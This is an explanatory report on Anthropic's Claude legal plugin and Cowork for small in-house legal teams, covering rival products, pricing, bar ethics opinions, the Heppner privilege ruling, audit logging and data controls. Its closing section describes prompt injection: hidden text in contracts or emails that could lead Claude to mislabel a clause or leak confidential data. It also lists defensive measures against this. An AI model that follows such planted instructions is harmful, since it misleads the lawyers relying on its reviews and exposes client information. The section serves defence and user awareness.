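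The data controls matter more to some buyers than to others. A law firm has to keep lawyers who act for one client from seeing the files of a client with opposing interests. An in-house team has only one client, but may still need to keep an employment dispute or a planned takeover confidential from most of the legal department. The Allens lawyers tested the early February version, before Anthropic gave administrators control over plugins.

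Since May, Claude has also been able to send work to Harvey through a connector, which covers general legal questions, analysis of the documents in a customer's Harvey projects, and research in some of Harvey's sources. A retailer that only sorts NDAs and reviews supplier contracts would have little reason to pay for both Claude and Harvey.

### Finding and checking the law

Under the original instructions, Claude had to refer questions of current law, such as whether a clause is enforceable in Texas, to a research service or an outside lawyer. With the connector from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, Claude can search CourtListener's millions of US court opinions. But a search may find a helpful decision that a higher court later reversed. Westlaw's KeyCite service is designed to catch this by showing how later courts have treated a case. Claude can use KeyCite, Westlaw and the guides in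 Practical Law through CoCounsel Legal, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant. Descrybe, which Anthropic lists among its free and low-cost connectors, also checks how later courts have treated a case.

Anthropic's May list had no connector to LexisNexis. In June, LexisNexis made Protégé, its own AI assistant, available inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a department that paid for Lexis could use it more directly through Microsoft than through Claude.

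OpenAI's figures for a rival product, Astra for Law, give a rough idea of how much a legal search index helps. The product combines the GPT-6 Astra model with such an index and instructions for legal analysis. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) reports that the product answered 54% of 200 research questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for the same model with ordinary web search. The instructions may account for some of the gain.

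In February, LawSites called the combination of private data and subject expertise the vendors' "ace in the hole". The free collections have weakened this advantage for US court opinions, but they do less to replace the guides and commentary that a publisher's own lawyers write.

### Instructions that anyone can read

Mark Allen of Zillow told Bloomberg Government that his colleagues said of some legal software, "You pay a lot of money for glorified prompts". A trademark lawyer at Reed Smith, a law firm, describes Anthropic's plugin in similar terms, but Anthropic doesn't charge for it.

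A legal department can use the files when negotiating with a software company. It can read how Anthropic tells Claude to review an indemnity, run a contract containing one through the vendor's product, and ask the vendor to explain any difference. The Reed Smith lawyer hopes for this kind of pressure on vendors, and expects that the products that survive it will justify their price with private data, deeper integrations or specialist expertise.

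Open instructions also let a team make its own corrections. A user can fix the plugin's mistaken GDPR deadline immediately, whereas a customer with the same problem in a closed product has to report it and wait. But nobody outside the team is responsible for the edited version, and if Anthropic later improves the file, someone on the team has to combine the two. The team also still has to test the tool on its own contracts, because the instructions don't show how reliably Claude follows them.

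### What a three-lawyer team would pay

gu-log's *Claude Legal Plugin Shakes Up Legal Tech* (2026), a blog post on the selloff, explained investors' fear with a $20-a-month subscription that reviews contracts. That was roughly the price of Claude's Pro plan. Three Pro subscriptions would cost the retailer $720 a year. With Team Premium, which adds the company-wide controls, three people would cost $3,600 to $4,500 at February's prices, if the plan's minimum size allows so few.

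Specialist products cost far more, but most of their makers don't publish prices. Vendr, which helps companies buy software, says Ironclad bases each quote on the number of contracts and users, features, set-up work and length of the agreement. Ironclad's *How Much Does Contract Management Software Cost?* gives $15,000 to $150,000 a year as the typical range for mid-sized companies. Bind, a competitor, cites Vendr figures from November 2026 that show a median of $40,492 a year across 372 Ironclad purchases.

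SpendHound's *Actual Ironclad Pricing 2026*, based on 160 customers, gives much higher figures: $71,142 a year for companies with 50 to 1,000 employees and $137,700 for larger ones. At the median staffing ratio, a company with three lawyers would be just large enough for the second group. The two sources may cover different kinds of customers, and a few very large purchases can raise an average well above the median. The retailer should treat $40,000 as a possible price and get a quote.

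Estimates for Harvey vary even more. LEGALFLY's *Harvey AI pricing*, also from a competitor, says Harvey's 2026 savings calculator for in-house teams implies $288 to $500 per legal employee per month. It also cites a buyer at a 100-lawyer firm who reported being first quoted $1,200 per user, or $2,400 with Lexis. Metronome estimates $12,000 to $14,400 per seat per year, or $1,000 to $1,200 per month, which is close to the lower quote.

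Sacra puts Legora's early price at about $250 per seat per month, with a minimum of ten seats, and says both companies now discount heavily. Bind removed such figures from its own page on Legora because it couldn't trace any of them to a source. CostBench's *Contract Management Pricing Benchmarks 2026* lists Agiloft at $500 to $5,000 a month, and its *CoCounsel by Thomson Reuters vs Harvey Pricing (2026)* lists CoCounsel at up to $500 per user per month. CostBench is a price-comparison site, so these are also rough estimates.

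| Product | Price or estimate | Date | Yearly cost for three lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin with Claude Team Premium | $100 to $125 per person per month | February 2026 | $3,600 to $4,500 |
| Ironclad | Median of $40,492 per company per year | November 2026 | $40,492 |
| Agiloft | $500 to $5,000 per month | April 2026 | $6,000 to $60,000, if the price covers the whole company |
| Harvey, from its calculator | $288 to $500 per legal employee per month | 2026 | $10,368 to $18,000 |
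| Harvey, from a reported quote | $1,200 per user per month | 2026 | $43,200 |
| Legora | About $250 per seat per month, ten seats minimum | Early price, undated | $30,000 |
| CoCounsel | Up to $500 per user per month | March 2026 | Up to $18,000 |

Legora looks much cheaper than Harvey at $250 per seat per month, but it has a ten-seat minimum. A team of three lawyers would pay for seven unused seats, which raises the price to about $833 per lawyer per month.

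Set-up work adds to all these prices. ContractSafe cites Vendr's estimate of $10,000 to $40,000 for a standard Ironclad implementation. With the median subscription, the first year would cost about $50,000 to $80,000.

The plugin's main set-up cost is the team's own time. If the retailer's lawyers spent 80 hours agreeing on positions, writing templates and testing the results, and each hour cost the company $100, set-up would cost $8,000, about twice the yearly subscription. However, a specialist review tool also needs the company's positions, so the retailer would have to do much of this work whichever product it bought.

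Sheena Ferrari's point about having to hire someone applies mainly to the technical work, which is the part a vendor is more likely to take over. Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Plans 'Codex For Legal'* (2026) similarly observed of Anthropic's larger May release that many lawyers would struggle with the plugins without some technical help, although no coding is involved. Large firms and sizeable in-house teams, it added, have that help. The Allens lawyers also doubted that teams without legal operations staff or engineers would get much from the February version in the short term.

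The retailer should compare prices only between products that do the same job. If it needs somewhere to store its contracts, spending $4,500 on Claude won't spare it the $40,000 for Ironclad. The plugin could, however, replace a separate tool for reviewing routine contracts if the retailer was about to buy one.

### Competitor or complement

Vendors' first public reactions were calm. Andy Wishart, chief product officer at Agiloft, told Bloomberg Government that the plugin didn't make Anthropic a direct competitor. But he assumed Anthropic saw it as a first version, and expected more from Anthropic and possibly from OpenAI and Microsoft. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said the release did "nothing to change our strategy" and that Claude remained one of the models Harvey's customers use. He didn't say whether the two companies compete.

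Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, agreed that both kinds of product have a place. Audet, Wicks and Friedmann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork Continues to Complement, Not Displace, Legal-Specific AI Applications* on 25 February that general counsel would still need specialist applications. Chris Audet still held this view after the May release, although he told Bloomberg Government that many clients were asking which of the two to buy next. A department that can afford only one has to choose between them, even if they work well together.

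Other analysts considered price the greater threat. Cottrill Research's *Is the Strong Reaction to Anthropic’s Move Into Legal Overhyped?* quotes Hugh Logue of the research firm Outsell, who said Claude wasn't better than the information companies' own products but thought they should worry about its pricing and speed. For routine NDAs, legal teams may well choose a cheaper tool that is good enough. The argument is weaker for research on a lawsuit, where missing one court decision can cost far more than a subscription.

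Zach Posner, co-founder of The LegalTech Fund, estimated in May that Anthropic might get 80% of the way to being a proper legal technology provider. He doubted that a company serving many industries would give enough attention to the last 20%, and expected the product with the best user experience to win. Posner invests in legal technology companies, so he would benefit financially if the last 20% proved hard for Anthropic.

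Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of Lawtrades, a company that supplies legal staff, called the May release "a clear win" for in-house teams short of money. She compared it to a Swiss army knife, useful for many tasks but not for those that need a specialized tool.

Kozaris and colleagues describe the best precedent. When Microsoft added tools for searching evidence in lawsuits to its office software, some people predicted the end of specialist products such as Relativity and Nuix. Most organizations ended up using Microsoft's tools for simple or early-stage matters and the specialist products for large, complex ones. The plugin's abilities suit a similar division of work. The retailer could use it for supplier contracts and leave the documents in a takeover to a law firm that uses Harvey.

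Unlike Microsoft, Anthropic supplies the technology its rivals run on, which limits the comparison. Rudy DeFelice of the consultancy Harbor pointed out in May that several legal AI companies build on Claude while Anthropic adds features that overlap with theirs. He thought this was only a first step.

### Rivals that became suppliers

Soon after the selloff, some legal software companies began adapting to Cowork, and by March they were already developing extensions for it, the Law Gazette reported. Harvey, Ironclad and Thomson Reuters had connectors in the May release. ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers* suggested that Harvey and Thomson Reuters were the two biggest names on the list of connectors.

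Thomson Reuters now has the most circular arrangement with Anthropic. It rebuilt CoCounsel with Anthropic's developer tools, so CoCounsel runs on Claude, and since May, Claude has also been able to send questions to CoCounsel. If the retailer's lawyer asks in Cowork about the Texas clause, Claude passes the question to CoCounsel, which uses Claude and Westlaw to prepare an answer and sends it back. The retailer pays Anthropic for Cowork and pays Thomson Reuters for CoCounsel, and Thomson Reuters is also Anthropic's customer.

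LawSites interprets the connectors as vendors' bet that joining Claude's ecosystem is better than staying outside it. Vendors keep their subscription income because a connector works only for people who have an account with the vendor. But lawyers may end up spending their day in Claude and seeing Ironclad or Harvey only as a source of answers. Vendors would then find it harder to charge for their own interfaces and workflows, and would depend more on their data.

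Mark Pike of Anthropic called the arrangement "a better together story". Vendors have protected themselves by also connecting to Anthropic's competitors. Harvey, iManage and Thomson Reuters connect to the legal products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Ironclad also has a ChatGPT plugin that lets users search their company's contracts in plain language. An Ironclad customer can therefore choose between Claude and ChatGPT without moving its contracts.

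### The general AI products that followed

Four other large technology companies promoted their AI products for legal work in the second half of 2026. The products differ greatly in how much they offer and who can use them.

| Product | Date | What it adds for lawyers | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Quick | In the news from 15 July | A web page with example prompts | Anyone, including on a free plan |
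| Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal | 25 August | Skills, connectors and partners' agents | Customers in a preview, including four law firms |
| OpenAI's Astra for Law | 17 September | A legal search index and instructions for legal analysis | Selected firms |
| Microsoft's Copilot for Legal | 15 October | More than 20 skills in Word and Microsoft's agent workspace | Copilot customers worldwide |

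Amazon's offering is the smallest. Artificial Lawyer's *Meet Amazon Quick ‘For Legal’* (2026) found a chat box and some prompts for tasks such as drafting an NDA, but no legal data of Amazon's own. By 23 July, Amazon had dropped the title "Amazon Quick for Legal" and said it had no separate legal product. The current page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still recommends Quick for finding precedents, extracting clauses and drafting from a company's templates. AWS's *Start using Amazon Quick for free in minutes* (2026) announced a free plan in April. Anthropic's February plugin has much more detailed legal instructions than Quick.

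Google's product resembles Claude for Legal more closely. Google Cloud (2026) lists skills for comparing NDAs and supplier contracts with a playbook, answering personal-data requests and tracking new regulations. The product also offers to build a playbook from a company's old agreements, much as Anthropic's setup interview does. Its connectors include LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. All four launch customers that Google named are law firms, but the skills would suit an in-house team too.

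OpenAI put more effort into legal research. Astra for Law's index covers more than 230 million web addresses with US statutes, regulations, court rules and other legal material, and takes its case law from CourtListener. Anthropic's customers can reach CourtListener's opinions through a connector, but OpenAI built the search into the product. *Introducing Astra for Law* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the product as a foundation for law firms and legal technology companies. In September, only selected firms had access, and OpenAI hadn't set a price or date for the version that software companies can build on. The retailer's three lawyers would be more likely to encounter it inside Harvey or Legora, which plan to use it.

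Microsoft is the most direct competitor for everyday contract work. In April it released a contract review tool for Word, with help from a team that came from the legal AI company Robin AI, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft Launches Its Own Legal Agent For Word*. Copilot for Legal adds skills for drafting from approved precedents, tracking obligations and preparing minutes. Longer jobs run in a Microsoft workspace called Cowork, which is separate from Anthropic's Cowork.

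In Microsoft's April tool, the AI model decides how a clause should change, and ordinary software makes the edit in Word as a tracked change. *Legal Agent for Microsoft Word for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that the tool first converts the document into a form that keeps its lists, tables, formatting and earlier tracked changes. Fixed rules then apply the edits, so the model doesn't have to generate every revision itself. This should prevent problems such as broken clause numbering, but it doesn't correct badly chosen edits.

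*Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that, by Microsoft's figures, more than 1,800 people generated nearly 100,000 edits during six months of early access and kept about seven in ten. That is roughly 55 edits per person, which could come from a handful of contracts each. People can also keep a poor edit or reject a good one, so these figures measure use rather than quality. Microsoft published no results from an independent legal test.

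The general subscriptions have similar prices. In 2025, PYMNTS's *AWS Debuts Quick Suite as a Secure, Lower-Cost Rival to Copilot* gave monthly prices per user of $20 for Amazon's newly launched Quick Suite and about $30 each for Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini Enterprise. At that price, Copilot for three lawyers would cost about $1,080 a year. Google may charge a different price for its legal edition. Microsoft's legal features require Copilot licenses but no separate installation, according to a Microsoft notice to administrators (2026).

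A retailer that already pays for Copilot therefore has good reason to try Microsoft's skills first, especially if its lawyers rarely leave Word. Claude's instructions, however, are open to inspection, and its practice-area plugins cover more kinds of legal work. The retailer could give both products the same playbook and five contracts its lawyers have already reviewed, and compare the results. Kozaris and colleagues recommend repeating such comparisons every six to twelve months and avoiding long commitments to any one provider.

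## What remains the lawyer's responsibility, and what are the risks?

Anthropic says in the legal plugin's notices that Claude helps with legal work but doesn't give legal advice, and that a licensed lawyer should review the output before anyone relies on it. Anthropic doesn't specify how thorough that review has to be. A lawyer could read only Claude's report, compare the report with the contract's main clauses, or read the whole contract.

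Claude missed problems in every published test, so a lawyer who reads only its report may miss problems too. For example, if Claude overlooks an appendix that excludes indemnities from the liability cap, the lawyer won't learn about the exclusion from the report. Anthropic doesn't specify where the reviewer should be licensed, but the plugin's default examples reflect US law, so a Dutch retailer needs a reviewer who knows Dutch law.

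### Competence, confidentiality and supervision

Each US state sets its own professional rules for lawyers, and most follow a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA concluded in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that the existing rules cover lawyers' use of generative AI. Alabama's bar has since taken the same view, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). Under the Alabama opinion, a lawyer who deploys an AI tool without basic checks on how it works and what it can get wrong fails the duty of competence.

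The Alabama opinion also lists what a lawyer should find out before entering client information: whether the vendor keeps prompts or trains on them, who can see them, what the vendor promises by contract, and how it secures the data. An in-house lawyer's client is the company, so the retailer's sales figures and negotiating positions are client information too.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a 2023 version and covers AI agents at the request of the state's supreme court. Lawyers must understand a system before using it, then review, verify and correct what it produces. Systems that do more on their own need more oversight. Lawyers must also reassess a system as its developer updates it. For example, when Anthropic changes the model behind Cowork, the retailer's lawyers should test the plugin again.

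Under California's guidance, lawyers must limit what an agent can access, because a poorly configured agent that can read email and client files may reveal information from one matter in another or expose privileged material. They also must not let an agent send client information externally without safeguards and human review. A California legal team that has turned on the Microsoft 365 connector's email tools could have Claude draft emails and a person send them.

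State bars differ on how the duty to supervise applies to an AI agent. Oregon's Formal Opinion 2026-208 concerns agents that law firms use to take on new clients. It requires lawyers to supervise the company that provides the agent and doesn't treat the agent itself as an assistant, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The State Bar of California says competence requires lawyers to supervise the agent. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, has one guideline for AI agents and another for supervising nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems. A cautious legal team would supervise both the company and the agent, by checking Anthropic's terms and security as well as Claude's work.

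Florida may set firmer limits. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a draft opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A committee is due to vote on the draft in the second week of December, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring. Under the draft, Claude could still help a lawyer write the retailer's answer to a delivery firm's claim for unpaid invoices, but it couldn't exchange settlement offers with the firm. Deciding whether to accept a $60,000 liability cap in a supplier's contract probably calls for a lawyer's judgment too, even though the contract isn't a claim.

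### Use by sales and purchasing staff

A purchasing manager can run `/review-contract` without a lawyer, and the original plugin tells users that a green NDA needs no review by counsel. If the manager then signs a bad contract, Claude's mistake is unlikely to release the retailer from it.

The lawyers who supply the tool have professional duties that the manager doesn't. California expects lawyers in charge of a team to set clear policies on AI and to train the nonlawyers they supervise. Alabama's opinion includes a warning about the unauthorized practice of law, or giving legal advice without a license. Its example is a law firm's website chatbot that gives specific advice without saying that it isn't an attorney and without a lawyer checking its answers. The lawyer who deployed the chatbot may be responsible.

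The retailer's case is different because its tool serves its own staff, not the public. The example is still a good reason not to let colleagues use the plugin unsupervised. The legal team could let sales staff sort NDAs using lawyer-approved criteria, require them to send any rated yellow or red to a named person, and keep contract reviews for itself.

On an Enterprise plan, administrators can enforce part of this policy by hiding the plugin from groups that shouldn't use it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. People in those groups can still paste a contract into an ordinary conversation with Claude and ask whether it is safe to sign, so the policy has to cover legal questions put to any AI tool.

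### The Heppner ruling

A colleague's questions to Claude can also become evidence against the company. Attorney-client privilege normally lets a client keep confidential discussions with a lawyer out of a lawsuit or investigation. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that the privilege didn't cover one man's exchanges with Claude.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that the government could read documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena in 2025, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defense, and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 documents recording the exchanges when it searched his home. Rakoff announced the decision on 10 February and gave his reasons a week later, noting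 that the question appeared to be new in the US.

Privilege requires a communication between client and lawyer, kept confidential, for the purpose of getting or giving legal advice. Rakoff found that at least two of these elements were missing, if not all three:

- Claude isn't a lawyer, so Heppner wasn't communicating with one.
- The exchanges weren't confidential. Under the privacy policy that Heppner had accepted, Anthropic could train Claude on what users typed and on Claude's answers, and could disclose data to third parties, including regulators.
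- Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from his lawyers when he used Claude, because they hadn't told him to use it. He couldn't have been seeking it from Claude either, since Claude disclaims giving any.

Rakoff called the last point a closer call. To support it, the government had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and Claude had said it wasn't a lawyer and couldn't. Anthropic includes a similar disclaimer in the plugin, which an opponent could use in the same way against an employee who ran the plugin alone.

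Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterward didn't make them privileged. Heppner had also typed in information from his lawyers, and Rakoff held that doing so gave up any privilege in it. If a sales manager pastes the legal department's advice into a personal Claude account to get a simpler explanation, the retailer could face the same argument about the original advice.

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared by or for a lawyer in anticipation of litigation. This argument failed because he had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

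### Rulings that point the other way

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, federal magistrate judge Anthony Patti in Michigan protected a plaintiff's AI material as work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. He wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. He reasoned that if uploading information to an AI platform ended the protection, hardly any document drafted with modern software would keep it.

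A federal court in Colorado reached a similar result on 30 March in *Morgan v. V2X*, according to Bean, Kinney & Korman's *AI Discovery After Heppner*. In both cases the person using AI had no lawyer. The Colorado court distinguished Heppner's case partly because people who represent themselves are both party and advocate.

These decisions are less helpful to a company than they may seem. A company generally can't represent itself in a US federal court, so the retailer's purchasing manager couldn't claim to be its advocate. The decisions also concern work-product protection, which applies only when litigation is expected. An ordinary review of a supplier's contract doesn't qualify, so the retailer would have to rely on attorney-client privilege.

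The law isn't settled even in New York. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier decision from his own district, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had protected a party's material without requiring proof that a lawyer directed the work. None of these trial-court rulings binds other courts.

### When company counsel directs the work

According to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), the court applied ordinary privilege principles to the facts, so it is an overstatement to say, as some commentators have, that using AI on a legal matter automatically gives up privilege. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, like an outside expert a lawyer brings in.

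Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* says the ruling left open, among other questions, whether the result would change if a lawyer directed the use of AI, or if a business contract guaranteed confidentiality and banned training on the user's data. Such a contract would answer Rakoff's point about Anthropic's privacy policy, but it wouldn't turn an employee's conversation with Claude into one with a lawyer. For this reason, Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* argues that the ruling also applies to nonlawyers who use business-grade AI.

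Talking to a lawyer beforehand may not preserve privilege either. King & Spalding's *Federal Court Rules Using AI Prompts May Waive Privilege* (2026) describes an executive who has an interview with in-house counsel, then asks an AI tool follow-up questions to help her get further advice. The firm thinks the resulting document is probably not privileged, at least in Rakoff's district.

Suppose thieves steal customers' addresses from the retailer's software supplier, and the retailer needs to know whether it is liable too. Its position would probably depend on who used Claude and why:

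| Use of Claude | Case for privilege |
|---|---|
| The company's lawyer uses a business plan to prepare legal advice | Strongest |
| A manager uses a business plan on the lawyer's instructions and sends the lawyer the result | Arguable, because Rakoff left the question open |
| A manager uses a business plan without being asked | Weak, even if the contract keeps the data confidential |
| A manager uses a personal account without being asked | Weakest, because the facts are closest to Heppner's |

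If the lawyer wants the manager's help, they could send a short written instruction to prepare a timeline of the theft with Claude so that the lawyer can advise the company. The instruction would be useful evidence later. However, material is privileged only if its purpose is legal advice, so a list of contracts due for renewal may not qualify even if the head of legal asked Claude for it.

Florida's draft opinion would have lawyers warn clients that prompts, files and chat histories they create with an outside AI provider may not be privileged. In a company, the lawyers' colleagues need this warning, preferably before a dispute starts.

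### Consumer and business accounts

Separate Pro subscriptions are the cheapest way for three lawyers to use the plugin, but the retailer would depend on each lawyer, including any who had left, to hand over old conversations. Anthropic classes Free, Pro and Max as consumer products, and Team and Enterprise as commercial ones, according to its *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*. On a commercial plan, the company appoints a Primary Owner, who manages the account and its data and can request exports of what users have entered.

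The privacy policy in the Heppner case dated from February 2025. Anthropic can change its terms, so the retailer should read the current ones for the plan it uses and keep a copy. The main points to check are whether Anthropic may train on the company's data, how long it keeps conversations, and when it may disclose them. For a team that handles unpublished deals and employment disputes, Team Premium's extra control is probably worth the higher price.

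Where Cowork runs also affects where its records are stored. In a local session, Claude works on the user's computer and the conversation history stays there, outside Anthropic's standard retention rules. Administrators can't manage or delete it centrally. In a cloud session, the history and files go into the user's Claude account. Cloud sessions are on by default for Team plans but off for Enterprise plans.

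A company that receives a legal threat therefore has another place to look for evidence. If the delivery firm threatens to sue over its invoices, the retailer's litigation hold should tell the accounts staff to keep their Cowork history, including anything stored on their laptops. Otherwise, someone could replace a laptop and lose the record of what they asked Claude about the invoices.

### Records of Claude's work

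For the plugin's first months, companies had no complete central record of what people did in Cowork. In late March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork activity was missing from audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API, which lets a company's software collect records from Claude. It told companies needing audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

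Anthropic has since removed the warning. Its current help page for administrators says the Compliance API covers Cowork on computers, the web and phones, but doesn't mention whether audit logs and data exports now cover Cowork too. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the Cowork coverage as a beta, or test version, for Enterprise customers. Companies can also stream Cowork events to their security software through the OpenTelemetry standard.

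| Record | Contents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance API | Prompts, answers, Claude's use of other programs, the user's identity and times | In beta for Cowork; not available on Team plans |
| Event stream | Files read or changed, skills used, and whether a person approved each action | Not a replacement for audit logs, according to Anthropic |
| Audit log export | Account activity over the past 180 days | Leaves out the titles and content of chats |

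Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes the limits of the audit log export. Even if the export now covers Cowork, it probably wouldn't show why Claude rated an NDA green. To find out, the retailer would need the conversation or a saved copy of the report.

A three-lawyer team on Team Premium gets the event stream but not the Compliance API. It can partly make up for the missing API by saving each report with the signed contract, along with the reviewer's name, the date and the playbook version. Anyone who later asks why the company accepted a $60,000 liability cap can then find the answer in the file.

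### Blocking files by label

Many companies use Microsoft Purview to label files and emails by sensitivity, for example "Confidential" or "Highly confidential". On 2 December 2026, Anthropic made generally available a setting that stops Claude from reading items with labels the company chooses. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* says the setting covers the Microsoft 365 connector and Claude's add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. For the add-ins, users have to sign in with an account from the company's Claude organization.

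The setting is available only on Enterprise plans, and an owner has to turn it on. Anthropic calls it a best-effort filter. It depends on the labels Microsoft reports, it doesn't cover every file or program, and it shouldn't replace a company's own access controls.

If the retailer plans to buy a competitor and labels the files "Highly confidential", Claude shouldn't read them through the Microsoft 365 connector. But a director might save a copy in a laptop folder shared with Cowork, which isn't among the places Anthropic lists. The retailer should therefore keep the takeover files out of any folder Claude can open.

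The block also applies to everyone who uses the connector with a company Microsoft account. If the retailer blocks a "Legal advice" label to keep sales staff from running documents with that label through Claude, its lawyers can't use the connector for those documents either. Blocking a separate label for the few matters that nobody should put into Claude would cause less disruption.

### Hidden instructions in documents

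Claude takes instructions as text, and the documents it reads are also text, so someone could hide wording in a contract or email that Claude mistakes for an instruction from the user. This is called prompt injection. Hidden text might lead Claude to describe a bad clause as acceptable, for example, or to send confidential information to an outsider.

Anthropic trains Claude to resist such attacks and uses software to detect them, but says the risk is still "non-zero". It advises users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, to watch for suspicious actions, and to limit browsing to trusted sites. A legal team can't follow this advice completely, because most of its files are sensitive and the contracts it reviews often come from the other side in a negotiation.

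The team can limit what Claude can access at once. If the retailer's lawyer puts the supplier's draft and the playbook in a separate folder and shares only that folder, hidden text in the draft can't make Claude read the employment files elsewhere on the laptop. Connected programs need separate limits, because Claude may still be able to search email or cloud storage. The playbook is also sensitive, since it contains the lowest cap the retailer would accept.

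Permissions to act need the most care, because an agent that can read but not send anything can do much less damage if it is misled. By default on Team and Enterprise plans, users must give approval in each task before Claude uses a connector tool that can change or send something. An owner can relax this rule, but a legal team has little reason to ask for that. Cowork also has a mode that approves actions automatically, which is available unless an owner turns it off.

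A company can limit which sites Cowork connects to, but the limits don't apply to web search, fetching web pages or connectors. Even if an administrator blocks every outside site, information could still leave through an email connector unless that connector is read-only.

These permissions don't protect the review itself. Hidden text could lead Claude to mark a $30,000 liability cap green without sending anything or opening a forbidden file, so no approval request would appear. The lawyer can catch the mistake by reading the liability clause in the contract.
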